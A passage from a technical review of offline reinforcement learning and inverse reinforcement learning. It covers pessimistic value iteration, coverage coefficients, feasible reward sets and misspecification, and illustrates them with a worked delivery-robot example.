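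The disappointment is smaller when the options differ more in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected the simulation numbers behind this finding, but the pattern remained.

An overestimate can disappoint the decision maker without causing a loss. In the example with three worthless options, the decision maker expects 0.85 and gets nothing, but no other choice would have been better. A loss occurs when a large error makes a poor option look better than a good one whose error is small. This is common in offline data, where some actions have thousands of trials and others have one.

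Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge about the options. If true values vary around zero with variance 1 and each trial adds noise with variance 1, the learner should halve the result of a single trial but multiply an average from 99 trials by 0.99. This remedy requires a trustworthy prior. Pessimism needs only a bound on the error of each estimate, but it underestimates nearly every option.

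### Three sources of loss

Jin and colleagues split the suboptimality of a planned policy into three parts. Let $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ be the learner's estimate of the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and following the plan afterwards, and let $\hat V_h(s)$ be its estimate of the plan's value from state $s$. The evaluation error compares $\hat Q_h$ with a correct one-step calculation:

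$$\iota_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s,a\big]-\hat Q_h(s,a).$$

A negative error means that the learner's estimate is too high. For the planned policy $\hat\pi$ and an optimal policy $\pi^\star$,

$$\begin{aligned}
V^\star-V^{\hat\pi}=\;&-\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)\big]+\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)\big]\\
&+\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\Big[\sum_a \hat Q_h(s_h,a)\big(\pi^\star_h(a\mid s_h)-\hat\pi_h(a\mid s_h)\big)\Big].
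\end{aligned}$$

The sum of errors over the planned policy's path is the spurious correlation, which adds up the overestimates along that path. The sum of errors over the optimal policy's path is the intrinsic uncertainty, which adds up the underestimates along that path. The last line is the optimisation error, which is zero or negative if the planner always takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$. When the transitions are known and only the reward is uncertain, these three terms are the last three brackets of the four-step proof, with the optimal policy as the reference.

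Spurious correlation here means that the plan and the errors come from the same data. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit whose rewards have normal noise of variance 1. The average reward over $N(a)$ trials of arm $a$ has an error with mean zero and variance $1/N(a)$. The optimal policy doesn't depend on the data, so its error averages out to zero over many datasets, but the planned policy's error does not, because that policy was chosen for its high estimate.

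For example, suppose the best action is worth 0.5 and has been tried so many times that its estimate is practically exact. An action worth 0 that has been tried only once has a 31% chance of looking better. If there are ten such actions, the chance that at least one looks better is 97.5%, and more trials of the best action would not reduce it.

### Pessimistic value iteration

To remove the spurious correlation, Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ while working backwards through the steps:

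1. Set $\hat V_{H+1}=0$ and start at the last step.
2. For each state and action, use the data to estimate the reward plus the expected value of $\hat V_{h+1}$ at the next state.
3. Subtract the penalty.
4. Raise any negative result to 0, and lower any result above $H-h+1$ to that number. These are the smallest and largest possible totals from step $h$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they assume.
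5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result and store that result as $\hat V_h(s)$. Then go back one step.

The penalty must be at least as large as the estimation error for all states, actions and steps at once, with probability at least $1-\xi$.

The table applies the method to the delivery robot, using invented estimates and penalties. The quick action in the alley has a high estimate based on very little data.

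| Step | State and action | Estimate | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | road, careful | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 2 | road, quick | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | alley, careful | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | alley, quick | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | depot, careful | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 1 | depot, quick | 0.314 | 0.2 | 0.114 |

With the penalties, the alley is worth 0.2 and the road 0.77, so the estimate for the quick action at step 1 is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.314. The planner chooses the careful action at both steps and loses nothing. Without the penalties, the quick action at the depot would have scored 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.884, against 0.82 for the careful one. The robot would have taken the short cut, chosen the quick action in the alley, and lost 0.64.

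As long as the penalties cover the errors, Jin and colleagues prove that

$$V^\star-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

For the robot, this bound is 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.2. The penalties make every $\iota_h$ zero or positive, so the spurious correlation is at most zero. That leaves the intrinsic uncertainty, whose terms are each at most twice the penalty, as in the one-step example. The expectation is taken only over the optimal policy's trajectories, so the penalty of 1 on the alley's quick action doesn't appear in the bound.

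This theorem can be derived from the two conditions on a learned reward. Define an implied reward

$$\tilde r_h(s,a)=\hat Q_h(s,a)-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s,a\big],$$

using the true transition probabilities. A planner that knew those probabilities and worked backwards with $\tilde r$ would obtain the same $\hat Q$ and the same plan, so the plan is optimal for $\tilde r$. The difference $r-\tilde r$ is just $\iota$, which lies between 0 and $2\Gamma$. The implied reward therefore satisfies monotonicity, and it undervalues the optimal policy by at most the right-hand side of the bound. For the robot, it is −0.05 for the careful action at the depot and −0.2 for the quick one, where the true reward is zero for both. Pessimistic value iteration thus charges uncertainty about transitions to the reward.

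### How large the penalty must be

Jin and colleagues worked out the penalty for linear decision processes, in which the expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a known list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$. With $K$ recorded episodes, the penalty is

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where the matrix $\Lambda_h$ summarises the features in the data and $\beta$ is a constant times $dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\xi)}$. An ordinary table of states and actions is a special case with one feature per entry. The penalty is then $\beta/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}$, where $N_h(s,a)$ counts the visits to the entry, so about four times as many visits are needed to halve it.

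They also proved a lower bound. Let $U$ be the expected total penalty along the optimal policy's path, without the factor $\beta$, so that the upper bound on suboptimality is $2\beta U$. For any algorithm, there is a linear process and a dataset on which the expected ratio of the suboptimality to $U$ is at least a fixed positive constant. So no method can avoid the dependence on how well the data cover the optimal policy.

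The two bounds match only up to a factor of $\beta$, which can be large. In a table with 256 entries and a horizon of 100, $dH$ is 25,600. Using separate episodes for each step reduces the factor $d$ to about $\sqrt d$, which would reduce the product to 1,600, but each step then gets only one episode in a hundred.

### Covering one policy or covering them all

The concentrability coefficient measures coverage with a single number. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it for a policy $\pi$ as the smallest number $C^\pi$ such that the policy visits no state and action more than $C^\pi$ times as often as the data do. In the notation used here,

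$$C^\pi=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

where $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the frequency in the data. They write $C^\star$ for the coefficient of an optimal policy. It is 1 if the data come from that policy, and infinite if the policy visits something that the data never contain.

Suppose a recorded robot chooses the quick action at the depot one time in ten and is careful everywhere else. The always-careful policy always takes the careful action at the depot, and the recorded robot takes it with probability 0.9, so $C^\star=1/0.9\approx1.11$. The short-cut policy has a coefficient of $1/0.1=10$. The coefficient is infinite for a policy that is quick in the alley, because the recorded robot is never quick there.

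Older analyses of offline learning often required a finite coefficient for every policy, which this dataset fails to provide. Pessimism requires only a finite $C^\star$. To see why, suppose the dataset has $N$ episodes and each entry appears about as often as expected, $N\mu_h(s,a)$ times. An entry that the optimal policy visits then has a penalty of at most about $\beta\sqrt{C^\star/(N d_h^{\pi^\star}(s,a))}$. Averaging over the optimal policy's path gives, for each step,

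$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{C^\star}{N}}\sum_s\sqrt{d_h^{\pi^\star}(s)}\;\le\;\beta\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^\star}{N}}.$$

The loss is at most $2H$ times this, and the bound does not depend on any other policy's coefficient. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a bound for processes that discount later rewards, and it depends on $S$, $C^\star$ and $N$ in the same way, apart from logarithms.

A naive planner, which treats the estimates as correct, has no such protection. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for every dataset size of 500 or more, there is a bandit problem with $C^\star$ at most 1.1 on which choosing the action with the highest average reward loses almost 0.3 in expectation. The best action makes up at least 91% of the data in these problems.

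Buckman and colleagues give an extreme example with 1,000 actions and rewards of 0 or 1. The best action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and was tried 10,000 times. Each of the others gives 1 with probability 0.01 and was tried once. About ten poor actions will have given 1 on their only trial and so have a perfect average, whereas the best action almost certainly gave 0 at least once. The naive planner therefore picks a poor action with probability above 0.9999, and its expected reward is then 0.98 lower than the best action's.

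Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty of $\sqrt{\log(2A/\delta)/(2n)}$ for an action with $n$ trials. With 1,000 actions and $\delta=0.01$, the penalty is 0.025 for the best action and 2.47 for the others. The best action scores about 0.965 and the others score at most −1.47, so the pessimistic planner chooses the best action.

A process with many states has far more policies than the thousand actions in this example. An eight-by-eight grid with four actions per square has $4^{64}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, policies that fix one action for each square, and an expert's recordings cover very few of them.

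### Turning pessimism up or down

Buckman and colleagues also analyse a planner that subtracts only a fraction $\alpha$ of the uncertainty, from none at $\alpha=0$ to all of it at $\alpha=1$. Let $u(\pi)$ be a bound, holding with high probability, on the error in the estimated value of policy $\pi$. The suboptimality is then at most

$$\inf_\pi\Big(\big[V^\star-V^\pi\big]+(1+\alpha)\,u(\pi)\Big)+(1-\alpha)\sup_\pi u(\pi).$$

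Suppose the uncertainty is 0.05 for the optimal policy and 2 for the least-known one. The bound is 2.05 for the naive planner, 1.075 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.1 at $\alpha=1$.

This bound is always lowest at $\alpha=1$, although they remark that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the extremes. For any fixed policy in the infimum, raising $\alpha$ changes the total at a rate of $u(\pi)-\sup_{\pi'} u(\pi')$, which is never positive. An intermediate value can still perform better in practice, because the uncertainties are upper limits and most errors are smaller.

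### A gridworld and four small games

To test these predictions, Buckman and colleagues compared four methods on an eight-by-eight gridworld. One copied the recorded policy and another planned naively. The uncertainty-aware method penalised poorly measured states and actions, and the proximal method penalised departures from the recorded policy whether or not the data supported them. Moves went in a random direction with probability 0.2, and rewards were 0 or 1, with a different average for each square and action.

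One experiment fixed the dataset at 2,000 transitions, fewer than eight for each square and action, and varied the recorded policy from random to optimal. The other varied the dataset's size from 1 to 200,000 transitions and used a recorded policy that acted at random half the time. Results were averages over 1,000 trials.

They expected copying to do well only if the recorded policy was good, and naive planning to do well only if the data were varied. They expected the uncertainty-aware method to need data only on good policies and to approach the optimum as the dataset grew, whereas the proximal method might never reach it. The plotted results followed these trends.

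For actions missing from the data, the gridworld planners filled in random rewards that averaged 0.5, while the true rewards averaged 0.75. These guesses were too low on average, so the predicted failure of naive planning on narrow data doesn't require a general upward bias, only a few guesses that are too high.

The other test used four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 transitions per dataset and neural networks instead of tables. Visit counts mean little for a neural network, because each update also changes its estimates for other states, so the proximal method was the only pessimistic one tested. Naive planning did well on varied data and poorly on data from a near-optimal player, and copying did better the closer the player was to optimal. The proximal method did well on both kinds of data and often beat the other two. The exception was Freeway, where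 it did little better than copying on mixed data, although naive planning was nearly optimal.

The evidence from the games is thinner than that from the gridworld. Each result averages three trials, and performance swung widely during training.

Neither test isolates the effect of $\alpha$. The gridworld used 1, chosen by a small manual search, and the games used 0.25, on scales that absorb other constants. Buckman and colleagues report no scores for a range of values, but they note that raising $\alpha$ moves the proximal method from naive planning to pure copying. On their theory's scale, the method is purely copying by the time $\alpha$ reaches $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The gridworld's discount factor of 0.99 puts this threshold at only 0.01, so with the full theoretical penalty the method cannot improve on the recorded policy. Tuning $\alpha$ properly would require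 trying policies in the environment, which the offline setting forbids.

### Whether pessimism is required

A large upper bound for naive planning does not prove that naive planning usually fails. Buckman and colleagues give a plausible but unproven argument that it will fail on most real tasks, because good policies are rare and most policies have little data. The planner will probably overrate some of the poorly measured policies and pick a bad one.

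Buckman and colleagues and Jin and colleagues present pessimism as the best choice in the worst case, but Xiao and colleagues showed that optimistic and neutral rules for offline bandits have nearly the same worst-case guarantee. They also showed that no rule meets the finer standard of coming within a constant factor of the best reasonable rule on every individual problem. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems with two actions each. A rule that favours one action does extremely well on one problem and worse on the other, so any single rule falls far behind some specialised rule on at least one of them.

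This impossibility result matters less in practice than it may seem to. With 100 trials of each action, the two actions in the proof's problems have true rewards of 1 and 0, in either order, and the noise has variance 1. The neutral rule picks the wrong action in fewer than one in a trillion datasets. Its loss may be many times that of a specialised rule, but both losses are negligible.

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a criterion that does favour pessimism. They divide a rule's loss on each problem by the difficulty of predicting the best action's reward, which is the smallest average error a good estimator could achieve if the best action were known. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of trials. For the optimistic and neutral rules, the ratio exceeds any such limit on some sequences of datasets, because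 these rules can lose a lot from an action with very few trials even when the best action's value is easy to predict.

The criterion is reasonable if the data are informative about a good action, as an expert's demonstrations are. But it favours pessimism, because it gives less weight to losses where the best action is poorly measured, which is where pessimism does badly. Xiao and colleagues accordingly describe their result as a characterisation of pessimism.

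There is much less reason to prefer a pessimistic planner when the data come from actions chosen uniformly at random. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses episodes recorded from such a policy and gives the same bound on the data needed for a pessimistic planner as for one that takes its estimates at face value.

At the other extreme, nearly pure expert data can favour copying. In a bandit with $C^\star$ below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data on average, so a learner can choose the most frequent action. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this learner's expected loss falls exponentially with the number of samples. For $C^\star=1.5$ and $N=500$ samples, their bound is below $10^{-12}$, whereas the pessimistic rule's guarantee is of the order of $\sqrt{C^\star/N}\approx0.05$. No single setting of the penalty gives the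 pessimistic rule the best possible rate at both $C^\star=1.5$ and $C^\star=6$. Copying the most frequent action fails completely once $C^\star$ exceeds 2.

This disadvantage disappears in one-step problems with two or more possible starting states. There, apart from logarithms, the pessimistic rule achieves the best possible worst-case rate for every value of $C^\star$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^\star-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N}.$$

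With purely expert data, $C^\star=1$ and only the $S/N$ term remains, which matches the rate of behaviour cloning. As the data become more mixed, the square-root term dominates and the loss falls more slowly with $N$. All these rates assume that the data include rewards, but demonstrations don't include them.

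## Which reward the guarantee refers to

Condition (b) requires the learned reward to be at most the true reward. When the data contain no rewards, many rewards explain the demonstrations equally well, and a learned reward may lie below one of them and above another. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate a formula that generates every feasible reward, meaning every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. They compare each estimated reward with its exact counterpart.

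### The reward mapping

The formula starts from a pair $(V,A)$, where $V_h(s)$ is a number for each step and state, and $A_h(s,a)$ is a non-negative number for each step, state and action. The reward is

$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s,a\big]-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}_h(s,a),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_h(s,a)$ is 1 if the expert never takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and 0 otherwise. After the last step, $V_{H+1}=0$. Zhao and colleagues call this formula the reward mapping and credit Ng and Russell with the result behind it.

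The first two terms are a shaped version of the zero reward: they add $V$ for the current state and subtract the expected $V$ of the next. On average over episodes they add up to $V_1(s_1)$, whatever the policy. The last term is a charge for actions that the expert never takes. The value of a policy is therefore

$$V_1^\pi(s_1;r)=V_1(s_1)-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h(s_h,a_h)\,\mathbf{1}_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

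Nothing is subtracted from the expert's total reward, so the expert gets $V_1(s_1)$. No policy can get more, so the expert is optimal for any choice of $V$ and $A$. The same calculation started at step $h$ shows that $V_h(s)$ is the value of following the expert from state $s$. For an action the expert never takes, $A_h(s,a)$ is its disadvantage, the amount lost by taking that action once and then following the expert.

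If the delivery robot's expert is careful everywhere, including in the alley, the formula reproduces the original rewards from these numbers:

| Step | State | V | Disadvantage of quick | Reward for careful | Reward for quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | depot | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.8 − 0.48 − 0.32 = 0 |
| 2 | road | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| 2 | alley | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |

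Zhao and colleagues let $V_h$ range between $-(H-h+1)$ and $H-h+1$, and $A_h$ between 0 and $H-h+1$. They state that the formula then generates every feasible reward with entries between −1 and 1, along with some larger ones. But the limit on $A_h$ is too small by a factor of two. In the earlier one-step example with true rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and −1, the third action has a disadvantage of 1.8, which is above the one-step limit of 1. Raising the limit to $2(H-h+1)$ fixes the result, because a disadvantage is the difference between two values that each lie within $H-h+1$ of zero. The original limit is large enough if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

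The learner estimates the mapping by replacing the transition probabilities and the expert's set of actions with estimates, and subtracting a penalty. Each pair $(V,A)$ then gives one learned reward. In the guarantee, the "true reward" is the reward that the exact formula gives for the same pair. The expert's own reward also corresponds to some pair, but the learner doesn't know which.

Suppose the learner picks $V=0$ and $A=1$ for the robot, so that careful actions earn 0 and quick ones earn −1. If the expert's own reward were the original table with 1 subtracted from every entry at step 2, the expert would behave the same way. But careful driving on the road would earn −0.2, which is less than the learned reward of 0.

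### The case where any plan passes

Setting $A=0$ removes the penalty, so every policy is optimal. The zero reward is the simplest example, but others look informative. For instance, keeping the robot's $V$ and setting $A=0$ gives a reward of 0.32 for the quick action at the depot, 0 for the careful one, 0.8 for both actions on the road and 0.4 for both in the alley, yet every policy has a value of exactly 0.8.

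A learner could estimate this reward perfectly and satisfy both conditions with no error. The planner could then return a policy that is quick at both steps, which loses nothing under the chosen reward but 0.7 under the original. The guarantee holds, but it does not restrict the plan.

Very small disadvantages are hardly better. If $A$ is 0.001 everywhere, no policy can lose more than 0.002 in two steps, so a planner with a tolerance of 0.01 may again return any policy.

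### A floor under the disadvantages

Planning in the source environment becomes safe if the learner sets $A$ to at least some $\alpha>0$ for every action that the expert never takes. This follows from the definitions, but the argument does not appear in the paper.

Let $z$ be the planned policy's loss under the chosen reward, and let $N$ be the number of non-expert actions it takes per episode on average. The loss is the expected total charge, which is at least $\alpha N$, so $N\le z/\alpha$. Under any other feasible reward whose disadvantages are at most $H$, each non-expert action costs at most $H$. The loss under that reward is therefore at most

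$$HN\;\le\;\frac{Hz}{\alpha}.$$

The guarantee also holds for the expert's own reward, although the learner never identifies it. When the expert is the reference policy, the two conditions imply $z\le\epsilon+\epsilon'$. If rewards can be as low as −1, disadvantages can reach $2H$ and the bound doubles.

Suppose the robot's learner sets $A=0.5$ for every quick action, and the planned policy takes the quick action at the depot one time in ten and is careful otherwise. Then $z=0.05$ and $z/\alpha=0.1$. The bound is 0.2, and the loss under the original rewards is 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.032.

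The bound is exact when a single wrong action loses the reward for the whole episode. Suppose the first action determines the reward at every step, including the first, and that the expert's action gives 1 per step while the alternative gives 0. A policy that takes the alternative with probability $z/\alpha$ has an expected loss of exactly $Hz/\alpha$. For $H=100$, $\alpha=1$ and $z=0.01$, that is 1 out of a possible 100.

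A larger $\alpha$ does not necessarily help. If the learner mistakes an expert action for a non-expert one, the error at that entry is the full value of $A$, so $z$ may grow in proportion to $\alpha$.

The argument also works if the expert is optimal only from the starting state, as Lazzati and colleagues assume. As long as a policy takes only the expert's actions, it reaches only states that the expert also reaches, and it loses nothing. The probability that it ever departs from them is at most $z/\alpha$, and it loses at most $2H$ in total if it does, so its expected loss is at most $2Hz/\alpha$.

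With $V=0$ and $A=1$, the loss under the chosen reward is the expected number of non-expert actions, so planning amounts to imitating the expert. In the source environment, the guarantee therefore adds little to what a good copy of the expert would provide. The choice of $(V,A)$ matters more when the dynamics change.

Requiring positive disadvantages also fixes which policies are optimal. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) define a transformation that can give a reward any new value function, as long as the same actions remain optimal and no others become optimal. If the expert uses every optimal action, the reward mapping with positive disadvantages is this transformation, so all the rewards it generates have exactly the same optimal policies.

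### Measuring error over the whole set

Zhao and colleagues measure the error of an estimated mapping $\hat{\mathscr R}$ by its worst pair. For a policy $\pi$ and a set $\Theta$ of pairs, the paired metric is

$$D_\Theta^\pi(\mathscr R,\hat{\mathscr R})=\sup_{(V,A)\in\Theta}d^\pi\big(\mathscr R(V,A),\hat{\mathscr R}(V,A)\big),$$

where $d^\pi$ is the value difference from condition (a). A stricter version also takes the largest value over all policies.

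Several earlier papers used the Hausdorff distance, which compares the two sets of rewards without pairing their members. It is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other set. It never exceeds the paired metric built on the same underlying distance, because the closest reward is at least as close as the one from the same $(V,A)$.

The Hausdorff distance can be much smaller than the difference between the two formulas at the same $V$. Zhao and colleagues show this with a construction that also applies to the robot. Suppose we measure the distance between two rewards only by their entries for the quick action at the depot, and the learner wrongly believes that this action always leads to the road. With $V=1$ in the alley and 0 on the road, the exact and estimated formulas differ by 0.8 at this entry. But each formula can produce any number there that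 the other can, by using a different $V$, so the Hausdorff distance is zero.

The pairing matters when a planner relies on the bound $Hz/\alpha$. A small Hausdorff distance means that some feasible reward is close to the learned one, but that reward's disadvantages might be zero. With the paired metric, the $A$ of the reward used for comparison is known.

Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) proposed a third measure. As Zhao and colleagues restate it, the measure matches each feasible reward of the true problem with one from the estimated problem. It then takes the policies that are optimal for the second reward under the estimated transitions, and measures how well they perform under the first reward in the true environment. It also makes a similar comparison in the other direction. The result is zero whenever the expert's policy is the same in both problems, however wrong the estimated transitions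 are.

Zhao and colleagues give an example where this measure is 0 and the paired metric is at least 1. In the true environment every action leads to state 1, and in the estimated one every action leads to state 2. They take $A=0$, with $V=1$ in state 1 and $V=0$ in state 2. Starting from state 1, the exact reward adds up to 1 over an episode. The estimated reward subtracts 0 instead of 1 for the next state, so it adds up to $H$. The gap is $H-1$, which is at least 1 when the horizon $H$ is two or more steps.

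The example proves that the measures differ, but its actions affect neither the rewards nor the transitions, so every policy is optimal under both rewards. Planning with either reward therefore can't produce a suboptimal policy.

A harmful case does exist. Suppose the robot's learner again estimates that the quick action at the depot always leads to the road. It picks $V=1$ in the alley, $V=0$ elsewhere, and a disadvantage of 0.5 for every quick action, so the learned reward for being quick at the depot is −0.5. Under the learned reward and the true transitions, the short-cut policy has a value of −0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.3, and the careful policy has a value of 0. A planner that uses the true transitions therefore takes the short cut and loses 0.5 under the exact version of the chosen reward. The measure of Lindner and colleagues is zero here because it assumes that the planner uses the estimated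 transitions with the learned reward, and such a planner would choose the careful policy.

### Scoring one reward at a time

Lazzati and colleagues gave up the aim of learning the whole feasible set. They score a candidate reward by the expert's suboptimality under it,

$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r)=V_1^\star(s_1;r)-V_1^{\pi^E}(s_1;r),$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy. A score of zero means that the reward is feasible, and a small score means that it is nearly compatible with the demonstrations.

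In their example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another is the same except that it gives 0 to the muffin. Neither is feasible, because both rate the cake above the muffin, but the first has a score of 0.01 and the second a score of 1. A learner accepts a reward if its score is below a chosen threshold, so the accepted set contains every feasible reward and some infeasible ones with low scores.

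They change the aim because learning the full set can require at least one query to the expert for every state. They prove this even for linear decision processes, using one with a single step and two actions. The first action earns the same unknown amount $\theta$ in every state, and the second earns 0. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, any $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, only $\theta=0$ is feasible. A learner that leaves one state unchecked can't distinguish the two cases, so it may need to query every state.

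The score barely changes between the two cases. If all $S$ states are equally likely at the start, an expert who takes the second action in one of them loses only $\theta/S$. With a million states and $\theta=1$, the score is one millionth.

The learner can estimate a reward's score by averaging the total reward in the recordings to estimate the expert's value, and exploring the environment to estimate the best achievable value. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in linear decision processes with $d$ features, on the order of $H^3d/\epsilon^2$ expert episodes, ignoring logarithms, are enough to estimate the score of every linear reward to within $\epsilon$. The number of exploration episodes is of order $H^5d^2/\epsilon^2$ when the permitted failure probability is not extremely small. Neither number depends on the number of states.

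A good score does not make a reward safe to plan with. Even the zero reward always has a perfect score. In the food example, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 0 for the cake and 1 for the soup has the same score of 0.01 as the first candidate, but a planner would choose soup under this reward and cake under the first candidate. The demonstrations don't show whether the expert prefers soup or cake. If the expert's own reward is 1 for the muffin and −1 for the cake, planning with the first candidate leads to a loss of 2. The score limits how much better than the expert a plan can look under the learned reward, but not how much that reward overvalues the plan.

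With offline data, the learner may be unable to compute the score. Lazzati and colleagues prove that unlimited recordings don't fix this if the recorded policy never tries some action, because the best achievable value may depend on where that action leads. They replace the score with its best and worst values over all transitions consistent with the data.

The faulty robot reward that gives 1 for being quick in the alley has a true score of 0.96 − 0.8 = 0.16. The careful expert's recordings alone are consistent with the quick action at the depot always leading to the road or always leading to the alley, so based on them the score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

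### Experts who make mistakes

All of this assumes that the expert is optimal. If the expert makes mistakes, the reward people care about may lie outside the feasible set. A learned reward can then be below a member of that set everywhere and still exceed the reward people care about.

How much damage this does depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, and its policy has suboptimality $\xi$ under the reward people care about. If the learner uses a floor of $\alpha$, the planned policy still takes at most $z/\alpha$ non-expert actions on average. Each costs at most $2H$ compared with continuing as the expert would. It follows that the total loss is at most

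$$\xi+\frac{2Hz}{\alpha},$$

so the expert's own loss simply adds to the bound.

Occasional slips can do more harm. Suppose the robot's expert takes the short cut at the depot one time in ten and is careful otherwise, so it loses only 0.032 on average. The reward mapping does not penalize an action the expert sometimes takes, so every reward it generates treats the two actions at the depot as equally good. The planner may take the short cut every time and lose 0.32, ten times as much as the expert. In a single decision, the planner can lose up to $1/p$ times as much as the expert by always choosing an action that the expert takes with probability $p$.

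One remedy is to allow for the mistakes. Lazzati and colleagues also define a feasible set for an expert whose suboptimality lies between known limits $L$ and $U$. They score a reward outside the set by how far the expert's suboptimality under that reward falls outside these limits. With suitable limits, the set contains the reward people care about, but the learner still can't tell which member it is.

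### Wrong assumptions about how the expert behaves

Another remedy is to assume that the expert chooses better actions more often. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ controls how consistently the expert picks good actions. Under this model, the nine-to-one ratio at the depot would indicate that the expert prefers the careful action.

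Skalse and Abate proved that when a learner assumes the expert is optimal, any departure from optimality removes the guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policies. The Boltzmann model gives that guarantee for any expert who takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often. The guarantee fails for an expert who usually takes a worse action, because the learner then infers that the worse action is better.

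A wrong value of $\beta$ only rescales the reward. The true gap between the two actions at the depot is 0.32, so the nine-to-one ratio corresponds to $\beta\approx6.9$. A learner who assumes $\beta=1$ infers a gap of 2.2. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the inflated reward can exceed the true one, so monotonicity may fail even though the plan is right.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a related model in which the expert trades reward against the randomness of its actions. They assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the learner knows how strongly the expert favours randomness. They state that if that assumption is wrong, their guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. This extra error resembles the additive term $\xi$ above, whereas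 the optimality assumption allowed a tenfold increase in the robot's case.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured errors in the reward with a *STARC* distance, which runs from 0 to 1. They proved that in any model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward, two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible and still lead to nearly identical behaviour.

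For example, a Boltzmann expert with $\beta=1$ that chooses once between two actions with rewards of 1 and 1.001 picks the second 50.025% of the time. Swapping the rewards changes this to 49.975%. The original and swapped reward functions rank the actions in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, but planning with the wrong one loses only 0.001. The distance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so a large distance need not mean a large loss.

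They also proved that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed transition probabilities can put the learned reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. The worst cases involve shaping terms that cancel only under the correct probabilities. Limits on $V$ and $A$ restrict these terms, which may make the result less of a problem for methods that estimate transitions from data.

Suppose the robot's learner estimates the probability that the quick action at the depot leads to the alley as 0.79 instead of 0.8, and sets $V=c$ in the alley and 0 on the road. The learned reward then overvalues the short cut by $0.01c$. If the short cut's disadvantage is 0.32, this error changes the plan only when $c$ exceeds 32, which is impossible at the last step because $V$ is limited to 1 there. If the disadvantage is 0.005, $c=1$ is enough to change the plan. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting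 the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward stays in the set.

More realistic models of behaviour can reduce the error in the inferred reward but not remove it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes attempts to account for people's attitudes to risk and how they discount the future. The paper reports that Chan and colleagues (2021) found large errors in the inferred reward when the model of behaviour was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved.

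Learning the model of behaviour from the same demonstrations doesn't solve the problem either. According to their review, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a learner that looks for the simplest combination of a reward and a model of behaviour always has degenerate solutions available. Some assumptions about how the expert behaves must therefore come from outside the demonstrations.

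## Learning a reward that meets both conditions

Zhao and colleagues give two algorithms whose learned rewards satisfy both conditions with high probability if the expert is optimal and the process is small enough to write down as a table. Reward Learning with Pessimism works from a fixed dataset, and Reward Learning with Exploration collects its own data. Both estimate the reward mapping, so they produce a learned reward for every pair $(V,A)$ in a set $\Theta$ that the learner chooses.

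### What the learner estimates

The offline dataset contains $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Expert feedback at each step is either an action sampled from the expert's policy or a yes-or-no answer about the recorded action.

The only unknown parts of the reward mapping are the transition probabilities and the set of actions the expert takes. The learner uses the observed frequencies to estimate the probabilities. If an action has no trials, the learner sets all its transition probabilities to zero, so the estimated value of the next state is also zero. An action counts as an expert action once the feedback has confirmed it.

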